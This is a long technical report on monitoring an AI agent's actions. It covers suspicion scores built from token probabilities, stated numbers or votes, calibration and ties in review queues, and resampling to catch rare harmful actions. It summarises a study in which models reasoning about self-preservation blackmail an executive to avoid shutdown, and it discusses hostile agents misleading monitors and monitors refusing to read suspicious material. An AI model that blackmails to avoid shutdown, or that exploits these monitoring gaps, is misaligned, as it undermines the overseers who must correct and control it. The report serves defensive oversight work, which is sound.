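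The probe needed thousands of labelled answers for training, while the token probabilities needed none. When the researchers applied the trained probe to the other collection of problems, the token probabilities beat it in five of six cases. The model's numerical precision and limit on answer length also changed, so the different problems may not be the cause.

### Which tokens count, and how many the API returns

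Deciding which tokens mean yes or no takes some care. A rule that accepts any token starting with "no" matches 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including " not" and " November". Gulati and Wunder compared a prefix rule with exact matching and found that the choice changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011, presumably because the models gave almost no probability to words like "November" when the prompt asked for YES or NO. Exact matching is still the safer choice for a new monitor.

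A commercial API also returns only the most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (December 2023) gave a maximum of five tokens per position, which OpenAI has since raised to 20. The documentation for LangChain, a software library for building on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 for Google's API.

To measure the effect of this cap, Gulati and Wunder recomputed their scores from only the top 20 tokens, using a score of 0.5 if neither answer appeared among them. This never happened in four of the six cases, and in the other two it happened for at most 7 of the 4,883 answers. The AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. The test simulated the cap on open-weight models rather than on a commercial service, but it suggests that a cap of 20 barely affects a yes-or-no score. They didn't test a cap of five, the maximum that Hsiao gives for GPT-5.4. The cap could affect a fine rating scale more,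 because a scale from 0 to 100 has 101 possible ratings and the API would return at most 20 of them.

If only one of the two answers appears in the list, the formula gives exactly 0 or 1. *MoVa* (2025), a method for classifying the moral values in a text, handles a missing label the same way. For a monitor, ties at 0 are harmless because nobody would review those actions anyway. But when several actions score 1, the monitor can't rank them against each other, and they are at the top of the review queue, where order matters most.

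Rounding can create the same problem. In the study, 68 to 96 percent of scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and the problems. For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, this was true of 1,270 of 1,319 scores, and rounding to two decimals would have left those with at most six different values. At full precision, no more than two answers were tied at the 5 percent cutoff. The company should therefore store the log-probabilities as the API returns them. Even then, small variations between identical requests could reorder actions whose scores are almost equal.

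### When the monitor reasons first

All of this assumes that the monitor gives its verdict immediately, as the models in the mathematics study did. A monitor that first writes out its reasoning may judge better, but that reasoning often settles the verdict before the monitor gives it. If the reasoning ends with "so this command is an attempt to install malware", the probability of "yes" will be close to 1, however doubtful the case was at the start.

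*G-VEval* (2024), a method for scoring image and video captions with GPT-4o, gives the mathematics. The probability of a verdict is an average over all the arguments R_j that the model might have written:

p(yes) = Σ_j p(yes | R_j) × p(R_j)

Suppose that in three runs out of ten, the monitor generates an argument that the command is suspicious and then gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. In the other seven, it generates the opposite argument and gives "yes" a probability of 0.01. The average is 0.30, but a single run produces a score of either 0.99 or 0.01. In the *G-VEval* experiments, scores varied little from one argument to another, so a single run approximated the average well. But captions may be an easy case. An ambiguous shell command seems more likely to produce conflicting arguments, and the company would then need several runs to estimate the average.

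Liu and colleagues used a compromise that needs only one run per item. They had the model write a list of evaluation steps once for each task and included that list in every prompt. GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings rose slightly, from 0.500 without the steps to 0.514 with them. A company could similarly have its monitor write a checklist for suspicious commands in advance. The checklist would give the monitor some guidance on each command without the monitor first generating reasoning that commits it to a verdict.

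### A score of 0.9 is not a 90 percent risk

A suspicion score can differ greatly from the probability that an action is harmful, because nothing in the calculation makes the two match. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor gives a score above 0.9 to 80 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 80 harmful and 999 harmless ones will score above 0.9, so only about 7 percent of these high-scoring actions are harmful.

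This matters if the company's program automatically blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning, so the company has to choose one by testing the monitor on actions it already knows to be harmful or harmless. If reviewers instead check the ten highest scores, only the order counts. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm would give them the same ten actions.

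*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to do this with a small labelled set: run the judge on every example and count how often it is right in each group. The share of all actions that the monitor will flag is then

false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × share of harmful actions

A small set of harmless examples can't establish that a monitor's false-positive rate is very low. With 200 examples, a monitor whose true rate is 0.5 percent has a 37 percent chance of raising no false alarms. On 4,000 requests a day, it would raise about 20. Ordinary work can supply plenty of harmless examples, but the company will probably have to write most of the harmful ones itself.

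The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the monitor, the monitor's prompt or the agent's tasks. Because providers keep retiring the models that return log-probabilities, a company that uses a hosted monitor should keep its labelled examples so it can test the next one.

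## What can replace log-probabilities when the API withholds them?

A company whose monitor returns only text can still get a graded suspicion score. It can ask the monitor to write a number, or ask it the same yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. It can also move the scoring to an open-weight model on its own machines and read the log-probabilities there. For most companies, the written number is the place to start, because it takes one call per action and recent models score actions fairly well this way. Its main weakness is that many actions get the same number.

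Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compared these methods in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, label texts from four datasets, with tasks such as classifying film reviews by sentiment and questions by topic. They measured how well each kind of score separated the model's correct labels from its wrong ones. The costs below are multiples of the cost of asking for the label alone.

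| Method | Cost | AUROC | Scores that fall on the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 1.0× | 0.623 | 0% |
| One stated number | 1.7× | 0.661 | 92% |
| Two best guesses, each with a number | 2.3× | 0.689 | 93% |
| Four votes | 4.0× | 0.573 | 100% |
| Average of four stated numbers | 6.8× | 0.678 | 45% |
| Stated number, weighted by token probabilities | 1.7× | 0.670 | 1% |

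The stated number ranked the labels better than the token probability did, and four votes ranked them worst. None of the methods did very well, and finding a model's honest mistakes on short texts is quite different from judging an agent's shell commands.

### Asking the monitor for a number

The strongest case for stated numbers comes from Hsiao, who tested 18 models on three datasets. AggreFact contains claims to check against source documents, SummEval contains summaries rated by experts, and HelpSteer2 contains chatbot replies rated by crowd workers. In the basic prompt, the judge answers "True" or "False" and states its confidence from 0 to 100, using a guide to what each part of the scale means. A monitor could do the same with "yes" and "no", and the company would use the stated confidence as the suspicion score after a "yes" and subtract it from 100 after a "no". For example, "no,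 90" would give a score of 10.

Hsiao added a warning to this prompt that began "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and told the judge to look for reasons it might be wrong. Hsiao also had the judge hold a short debate within a single reply, arguing for "True" and then for "False" before deciding.

On AggreFact, the two additions reduced the calibration error of all ten models that Hsiao tested. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a judge states and how often the claims turn out to be true. It fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a second table in the study has 9.1 and 3.3), from 12.7 to 9.1 percent for GPT-5.4, and from 13.1 to 11.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the additions, the five older models lost an average of 1.8 points in balanced accuracy, which weights true and false claims equally, while the five newer ones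 gained 0.7 points.

By itself, the warning cut the newer models' calibration error by 3.6 points, while the debate alone hardly changed it. The debate mainly made the judges use more of the scale, whereas free-form reasoning bunched the scores together, probably because the reasoning had already committed the judge to one answer before it gave a number. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the debate to the warning made calibration about two points worse, so a company with a GPT monitor might try the warning alone first, which also requires less output.

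A company shouldn't copy the warning word for word. Hsiao also warned the judge that it was especially overconfident when it answered "False", which in these tasks meant rejecting a text. An equivalent sentence in a monitor's prompt would discourage the monitor from flagging actions. That might help a company with too many false alarms, but it would be an odd default.

A review queue depends only on the order of the scores, so better calibration doesn't necessarily improve it. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, recalibrated the scores of five judges without changing their order. Correlation with the reference labels rose by about 23 percent on average, but the judges became no better at picking the best of several answers.

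Hsiao found that stated confidence has overtaken token probabilities on recent GPT models. The comparison used SummEval and the expected-rating method of Liu and colleagues, and it measured how much each score's agreement with the experts depended on the experts agreeing with one another. On the more subjective tasks, token probabilities held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence's average agreement with the experts also rose with each release, while that of token probabilities fluctuated.

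This result is encouraging for companies that have lost log-probabilities, but it comes from only four models, all from one developer, judging three qualities of news summaries. The token-probability prompt included neither the warning nor the debate, so the prompts may account for some of the difference. Hsiao also leaves many agent tasks out of scope. None of the summaries was written to get past the judge, as an untrusted agent's output might be.

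Landesberg's work gives some independent support, though again mostly about calibration. On 490 pairs of chatbot answers, he asked the judge for the probability that answer A was better and also read it from the judge's token probabilities. The average calibration error was 0.12 for the stated probability and 0.27 for the token probability. Where the token probability of A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A was the better answer only 61 percent of the time.

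A company that switches between token probabilities and the model's stated confidence needs a new threshold. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the same model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other.

### Ties, noise and the choice of scale

Models tend to repeat a few confidence values, which leaves few places to set a threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one set of film reviews, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. Setting aside the least certain 23.6 percent of the reviews left the model 97.9 percent accurate on the rest, but reaching 98 percent meant moving to the next available threshold and setting aside 39.7 percent. They saw the same clustering with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

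Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found similar problems in 12 open-weight judges. They had each judge separately rate the two responses in pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1 percent of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 42.5 percent. On a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1 percent.

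A single stated rating is noisy as well as coarse. When asked for each rating ten times, even the most consistent judges in the study gave their most frequent answer only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

A finer scale helps only if the model uses the extra values. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 could choose from 101 whole numbers but used only about 20, so 66.5 percent of comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. If a monitor spread the company's 4,000 daily requests evenly over 20 values, 200 requests would share each value, five times what the reviewer can check.

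Averaging repeated scores breaks many of these ties. In a pilot by Landesberg with 500 prompts and four candidate answers each, the top score was tied in 99 percent of cases. Averaging five scores per answer reduced this to 29 percent. But the judge's rate of picking the best answer rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent, so much of the new ordering was probably noise. Scoring every answer once, then rescoring only the top two when they were close, reached 51.0 percent with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

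The company could do something similar at its review cutoff. Suppose 15 of the day's requests score above 90 and another 60 score exactly 90. The first 15 go to the reviewer, who has time for 25 more. To choose those 25, the company could score each of the 60 tied requests four more times, which would add 240 calls, or 6 percent, to the day's 4,000.

A protocol could also show the monitor two tied requests at a time and ask which is more suspicious. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 nearly always made a choice, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, but its written scores didn't show the difference. Putting 60 requests in order takes about 300 comparisons with an ordinary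 sorting method. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each candidate separately.

The choice of number scale also affects the scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on 13 number scales and converted the scores to a common range of 0 to 100. Compared with a plain 0-to-5 scale, 14.2 percent of the scores moved by more than 10 points. Tasks that called for judgment, such as rating writing, were more sensitive to the scale than tasks with a checkable answer. Deciding whether a command looks suspicious is probably closer to a judgment task.

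The worst scales were odd ones that nobody would choose for a monitor. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, for example, the judge's usual top mark was 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. But even the ordinary scale from 0 to 100 moved 5 to 24 percent of scores by more than 10 points, depending on the benchmark. Telling the judge what earns the maximum score reduced the share of mathematics answers with large shifts on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale from 64.8 to 3.2 percent. On open-ended chatbot prompts, the share fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent.

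Kim and colleagues measured how far scores moved but not how often two answers swapped rank, so we can't tell from their results how much a review queue would change. The results show that a threshold chosen on one scale may not work on another. A company should choose a plain scale and describe the kind of action that deserves the top score.

### Counting yes-or-no votes

Voting replaces the monitor's probability of "yes" with an estimate. The company asks the same question n times and uses the share of "yes" answers as the score. If each answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the monitor says "yes" with probability p, one answer has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, so its standard error is

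SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the monitor's probability of "yes" is 0.02 for one action and 0.08 for another. With log-probabilities, one call for each action would show that the second is four times as likely to get a "yes". With votes, the company has to separate two noisy averages that differ by 0.06. The variances of the two averages add up, so for the difference to equal two standard errors, the number of votes per action must be

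n = 4 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.06² ≈ 104

At that point, the votes rank the two actions correctly about 98 percent of the time. Collecting 104 votes on each of 4,000 daily actions would take 416,000 calls a day.

Ten votes per action are too few to rank the two actions reliably. The first action gets no "yes" votes with probability 0.98 to the power of 10, or 82 percent, and the second with probability 0.92 to the power of 10, or 43 percent, so both score zero about 35 percent of the time. Overall, 10 votes each rank the two actions correctly about half the time, tie them 42 percent of the time, and reverse them 9 percent of the time. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a review of how studies measure confidence, lists one study in which probabilities were estimated from ten samples because token probabilities were unavailable.

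Votes are much more efficient when the monitor's probability of flagging an action is far from 0 and 1. Separating probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 by two standard errors takes only 19 votes per action. A company could therefore use a stated number to pick the day's 100 most suspicious actions, then rank them with 1,900 votes, each a separate call. This wouldn't catch a harmful action that the monitor rarely flags, because the first step would already have dropped it. An agent that is hiding what it does could easily take such actions.

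Voting also requires the answers to vary, so the fixed temperature of 1 on recent Claude models suits it. If the monitor answers immediately, without reasoning first, the share of "yes" votes estimates the probability that the API withholds.

When a monitor reasons before answering, votes have one advantage over a single reading of the log-probabilities: they average over the arguments the monitor might write. In the earlier example, where three arguments in ten led to "yes", 20 votes would estimate the average of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10. However, the company pays for a whole argument with each vote.

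If the company is already paying for repeated calls, it should probably ask for a number each time instead of a vote, because a number can carry more than the one bit of information that a vote carries at most. In the Qwen3-32B test, averaging four numbers gave an AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.573 for four votes, but cost 1.7 times as much. Neither method corrects a monitor that misinterprets a command, since more repetitions only bring the estimate closer to the monitor's average answer, which may be wrong.

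### Moving the scoring to an open-weight monitor

An open-weight monitor gives the company its log-probabilities back. The question is how much judging ability the company gives up in return.

The best open-weight judges grade answers almost as well as at least one recent closed model. Kim and colleagues had 17 judges grade GPT-5-mini's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and measured how well the grades separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.930 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 0.919 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Small models did worse, with Qwen3-8B scoring 0.841 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.696. All the judges wrote their grades as numbers, so none of these results relied on log-probabilities.

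Evidence on agents is thinner. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) had the large open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B classify agent trajectories from two sets as safe or unsafe. It was right on 83.8 percent of one set and 76.6 percent of the other, but the study included no closed models for comparison. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, trained for this task. Its accuracy was 92.2 percent on one benchmark and 72.4 percent on a harder one. On the harder benchmark, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was close to those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

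Guard models with specialized training can still miss unsafe actions. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes the earlier version, reports that some existing guard models raise few false alarms but miss many unsafe trajectories because they overlook unsafe steps in the middle. Misses are worse than false alarms for a control protocol, since the reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a missed action. Reading such a model's token probabilities might recover some of the missed cases, if the model gives them a somewhat higher probability of "unsafe" than it gives safe trajectories.

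None of these tests measured the share of harmful actions caught when reviewers can check only one percent of actions, and none included an agent that was trying to mislead its monitor. They also didn't include the newest models, since OpenAI has released the GPT-6 family since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. A near tie with GPT-5.4 doesn't show that an open-weight monitor will understand what an agent running on GPT-6 Astra is doing, and precise probabilities won't help if the monitor doesn't understand it.

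Closed monitors can also refuse to read suspicious material, which leaves the company without a score on the actions it most needs to rank. *BraveGuard* (2026), a project that trains guard models for agents, reverted to GPT-5.4 as its judge of unsafe trajectories because GPT-5.5 refused the judging prompt too often.

The regained log-probabilities are worth a lot if the alternative is a bare yes-or-no verdict, and less if it is a stated number. Merdjanovska and colleagues combined the two by having the model state a two-digit number and then averaging over the digits it might have written:

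score = Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose a monitor writes 95, with probabilities of 0.7 for a first digit of 9 and 0.3 for an 8, then 0.8 for a second digit of 5 and 0.2 for a 0. The score is 87 + 4 = 91. The formula is approximate because the second digit depends on the first. On the film reviews, it increased the number of different scores from eight to 630, and the company in the earlier example would have needed to set aside only 28.1 percent of the reviews to reach 98 percent accuracy. Although the method got rid of the ties, it hardly improved the ranking overall, with the AUROC over all four datasets rising only from 0.661 to 0.670.

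That suggests, as a rough rule, that moving to a large open-weight model is worthwhile if it judges about as well as the hosted one and the company can afford to run it, but that moving to a small general-purpose model to get its log-probabilities probably isn't.

Some open-weight models also return probabilities that don't work as scores. Girrbach and colleagues tested how often judges rated the better of two responses higher, breaking ties at random. Replacing the written rating from 1 to 10 with its expected value under the model's probabilities raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 76 to 80 percent but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74 to 64. Asking Qwen3 14B whether each response was good, and using its probability of "yes" as the score, gave 78 percent. Prometheus, a model trained to be a judge, failed at both methods because it didn't follow the new prompts. The company should try several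 methods on its labelled examples before choosing one.

With the weights, the company can also train the monitor. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning that teaches a model to state its confidence more accurately. The fine-tuning also improved scores computed from token probabilities, raising their AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on tasks like those in the training data.

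A company can get these benefits while keeping its hosted monitor. It can rank the day's actions by the score the hosted monitor writes out, and use an open-weight model's log-probabilities only to order actions with the same score. The stronger hosted model's scores then still determine which actions reach the top group, and the weaker open-weight model only replaces the random draw among ties.

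## What can repeated samples from one context show?

A suspicion score rates only the action the agent took. If the company's agent would install a package from an unknown address in 5 percent of its replies at step 17, a single reply will usually look the same as one from an agent that never would. Resampling can distinguish the two agents, but it may take many samples.

### How many draws it takes

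Let p be the probability that a single reply shows the behaviour. A reply lacks it with probability 1 − p, so if the draws are independent, k replies all lack it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, ten draws show it 40 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, the overseer needs

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

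draws, which comes to 58.4, or 59 after rounding up. For small p this is roughly 3/p, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many draws.

| Probability per draw | Chance of seeing it in 10 draws | Chance of seeing it in 60 draws | Draws needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 2,995 |

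The formula also limits what a clean result proves. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 60 draws, the upper 95 percent bound on its rate is the p at which 60 clean draws would happen 5 percent of the time:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

An agent with a rate above 4.9 percent would pass this test less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 4.9 percent, because that probability also depends on what the overseer believed beforehand. The bound is 26 percent after ten clean draws and 95 percent after one, so a single harmless action rules out almost nothing.

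### What single samples have missed

Tests on small open-weight models suggest how much a single sample can miss. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests and drew 20 replies to each, five at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The labels varied across the 20 replies for 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single reply matched the label from many replies 92.5 percent of the time.

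Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama 3.1 8B replied once to each request, always choosing the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. Over 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

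The "at least one" measure is fragile, however, because it also counts the judge's mistakes. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would find a "harmful" reply to 63 percent of requests even if the model never wrote one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible. In Larsen's study, two judges labelled the same Llama replies, and the labels changed for 32 percent of requests under one judge and 27 percent under the other. A company whose monitor has a false-positive rate of 1 percent should expect at least one false alarm in 45 percent of its 60-draw tests.

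### Rates, typical actions and examples

An overseer might resample to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, to judge whether a particular action is typical of the model, or to collect examples for a person to examine. The right number of samples depends on the purpose.

Estimating a rate takes the most draws. If 3 of 60 replies install from an unknown address, the estimate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 14 percent. The overseer also has to fix the number of draws in advance. If the overseer instead draws until the first bad reply and divides one by the number of draws, the estimate will average about 16 percent when the true rate is 5 percent.

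Ten draws can be enough to judge whether an action is typical. Exact commands seldom recur, so the overseer has to group them by what they do, for example by where the package comes from. If a group has probability p, the chance that the original action falls in it and none of ten new draws do is p(1 − p)^10, which is at most about 3.5 percent. An action whose group doesn't recur therefore looks suspicious, but only if there are few reasonable ways to proceed, because when there are dozens, most honest actions won't recur either.

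Even an honest agent will also take many unusual actions at scale. If it makes a one-in-50 choice at one step in 50, its 4,000 daily requests include 80 such choices, twice what the company's reviewer can read. An agent that installs the bad package in every sample, meanwhile, looks typical. The comparison can help order the review queue, but it can't replace a monitor that reads the command. Control researchers have found that resampling suspicious steps can make an agent's attacks much less likely to succeed.

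Collecting examples of bad replies places the fewest demands on sampling, because the examples don't have to be representative. If 5 percent of replies are bad, 100 samples yield five bad ones on average. The overseer can stop once there are enough, raise the temperature where the API allows it, or have the monitor pick out the worst replies. Examples collected this way can't also be used to estimate the rate of bad replies.

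### When a bad sample is incriminating

A bad sample from an agent is often just a mistake. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that resampling the tool call from the same starting point rescued about 15 percent of the groups of tool-using attempts that had originally failed. In those cases the agent could do the task but had happened to sample a bad tool call.

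A sample is evidence of bad intent only if it is more likely to come from a hostile model than from an honest one. Suppose an honest model would install from the unknown address in 2 percent of draws and a hostile one in 10 percent. One bad draw is then five times as likely from the hostile model, but if hostile models are rare, the model is probably still honest. Five bad draws in 50 are about 68 times as likely from the hostile model, and 50 clean draws are about 71 times as likely from the honest one.

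All of this depends on the honest rate. If the repository contains an old setup guide that recommends the address, an honest model might follow it in 10 percent of draws too, and then the five bad draws are no evidence. The company can't look up this rate, and an average over other tasks wouldn't reflect the setup guide's effect. It can estimate the rate by giving the same 16 steps to a trusted model, usually a weaker one that the company doesn't suspect of working against it, and counting how often that model makes the same choice.

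The comparison is imperfect. A weaker model will make some mistakes that the agent wouldn't, which can make a hostile agent look normal. It also has to continue work that another model began, without that model's encrypted reasoning. Both rates are also estimates. If the trusted model makes the bad choice in 4 of 100 samples and the agent in 12, the eight-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

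The content of the bad draws may be more informative than their number. Honest mistakes tend to vary, with a wrong version in one draw, a misspelled package in another, and an outdated address in a third. Ten bad draws that all lead to the same unknown server are harder to explain as accidents, unless something in the context points to that server. In that case, the trusted model would probably go there too.

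### Resampling the reasoning

A motive that appears in one sample of a model's reasoning may have little to do with its action, so reading the reasoning may be a quicker but less reliable way to tell intent from error. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open-weight reasoning models. In their fictional scenario, the model runs a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each model, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and went through them sentence by sentence, drawing 100 new continuations from each point.

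Models often return to an idea after someone removes it, so the researchers counted how many interventions it took to keep the idea from coming back. Statements about self-preservation, such as the model putting its own survival above ethics, took the fewest interventions of any category, about one to four. Removing them completely barely changed what the model ended up doing. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan had a larger effect.

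Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether the models care about survival. Still, an overseer who finds a sinister sentence in one sample should check whether the model's action depends on that sentence before treating it as a motive.

Another of their experiments bears on where the overseer should start resampling. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and chose reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, gave the model progressively longer beginnings of that reasoning, and sampled 100 answers from each. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing the increase.

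An agent's trajectory could carry a bias forward in the same way. If the agent wrote the unknown address into a configuration file at step 12, nearly all the samples at step 17 may use it, and the installation will look typical. The overseer should then also resample from step 12 or earlier. Customers of the newest GPT and Claude models can resample between steps, but they can't repeat the sentence-by-sentence experiment. That requires readable reasoning and a way to continue from the middle of it.

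### Behaviours too rare for plain sampling

When a behaviour's probability is far below 1/k, k draws will almost always miss it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that we can't tell from such a result whether the probability is one in 10 billion or far smaller. They studied a related problem, in which the input varies and the model always picks its most likely token. For three small models, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per setting to find tokens that the model picked at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then tried to estimate those rates with 65,536 model calls.

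Importance sampling worked best. It searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for this bias. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations worked less well, but both methods beat plain sampling.

Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to replies from a fixed context. They altered the model's activations so that it wrote harmful replies more often, and estimated the original model's rate as

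rate = (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to reply x_i. A harmful reply that the altered model is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth of a reply. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. It requires the model's weights, but the researchers suggest that a future version might need only prefilling and output probabilities. Those are two of the controls that the strongest commercial models no longer offer.

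A later method, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), keeps the original model but redistributes the sampling effort. The paper puts the number of draws that plain sampling needs to estimate the probability of a one-in-100,000 event at around a million. The method pauses partway through the replies, copies those in promising groups, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. On one story prompt, the best version reported was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, but it relied on the model's internal representations. A version guided only by an outside score of the text was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. An API customer could at most run this second version, and only with prefilling.

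A company might also care less about one context than about all of them together. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic-led study, extend the detection formula to n different queries, each with its own probability p_i:

P(at least once) = 1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)

If each of the agent's 4,000 daily requests had a 0.05 percent chance of producing a harmful action, the chance of at least one that day would be 86 percent. Sixty samples from any one of those contexts would have only a 3 percent chance of including a harmful action.

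They introduce a way to forecast the worst queries from a small test set. They estimate each query's probability, p, convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries. They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using up to 90,000 queries to simulate deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

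Most of these experiments used the log-probability of a particular harmful text, and Claude's customers can't read log-probabilities. A smaller test used only sampling, with at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones. A company could build its test set from past agent steps, but a new kind of task would weaken the forecast.

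A zero count still needs interpreting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the choice of estimation method depends on whether underestimates or overestimates do more harm. In the paper's tests, a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more. Underestimates are usually worse for an overseer, so after 60 clean draws it's safer to plan for a rate of 5 percent than for zero.

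### When the formula fails

The detection formula assumes independent draws. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes the same assumption but warns that shared model state or conditions on the provider's servers could make the replies correlated, and the intervals would then be too narrow. In an extreme case, a cache or a fixed seed might make all the answers in a batch identical. Sixty draws in six batches would then count as only six independent draws, and a clean result would leave an upper bound of 39 percent instead of 5 percent.

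Small changes to the context can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, which sometimes changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, the worst of 25 rewordings raised that probability from 0.02 to 45 percent. An overseer who shortens the trajectory or loses hidden reasoning before resampling may therefore measure how the agent tends to behave in a different situation.

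The agent must also behave the same way on every draw, but the provider might change the model or its serving software between the original action and the repeats. The agent has no memory of earlier draws, so it can't wait until after the sixtieth to misbehave. However, its choice could depend on something that differs between the live request and the repeats, such as the time in a tool result. The company can reduce this risk by sending back the recorded tool results instead of running the tools again. If the requests are identical, the model can't tell from their contents which is the original and which is a repeat.

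## Can an outside overseer reproduce the same context, and at what cost?

An overseer who has only the API can usually reproduce the context of an agent's next action by sending the same request again. At November 2026 prices, sampling five extra actions at each of the 40 steps of the software-maintenance job would cost about $15, more than half of it for hidden reasoning. But the overseer can't restart the model from the middle of its reasoning, and can't try out several of the sampled actions without a separate copy of the files for each.

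### What has to be the same

Two draws share a context if everything that affects the probabilities of the next reply is the same for both. For a single reply, this means the model, its settings, and the text and images in its input. The agent's files affect that reply only through the tool results in the input. To run the sampled action and let the agent continue, the overseer also needs matching files and services.

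| What must match | How it can differ without anyone noticing |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The program inserts the current time into each request |
| Tools | The program adds or rewords a tool partway through the job |
| Messages | The program deletes an old reminder, or a linked file changes |
| Reasoning blocks | The server drops blocks that the account or model can't read |
| Model version | A fallback model answers, or the provider updates the model |
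| Settings | The program changes the reasoning effort |
| Files and services (only if the agent continues) | An earlier draw's action has already changed them |

Agent programs routinely introduce such differences for harmless reasons. For example, a program that converts replies into its own format may discard a reasoning block because its readable part is empty. OpenAI explains that GPT-6 can keep working while a tool runs, so when a result arrives also becomes part of the history. The company should save every request exactly as it sent it and resend the saved copy. It should also put images and documents in the request itself, because a link may lead to a different file the next time.

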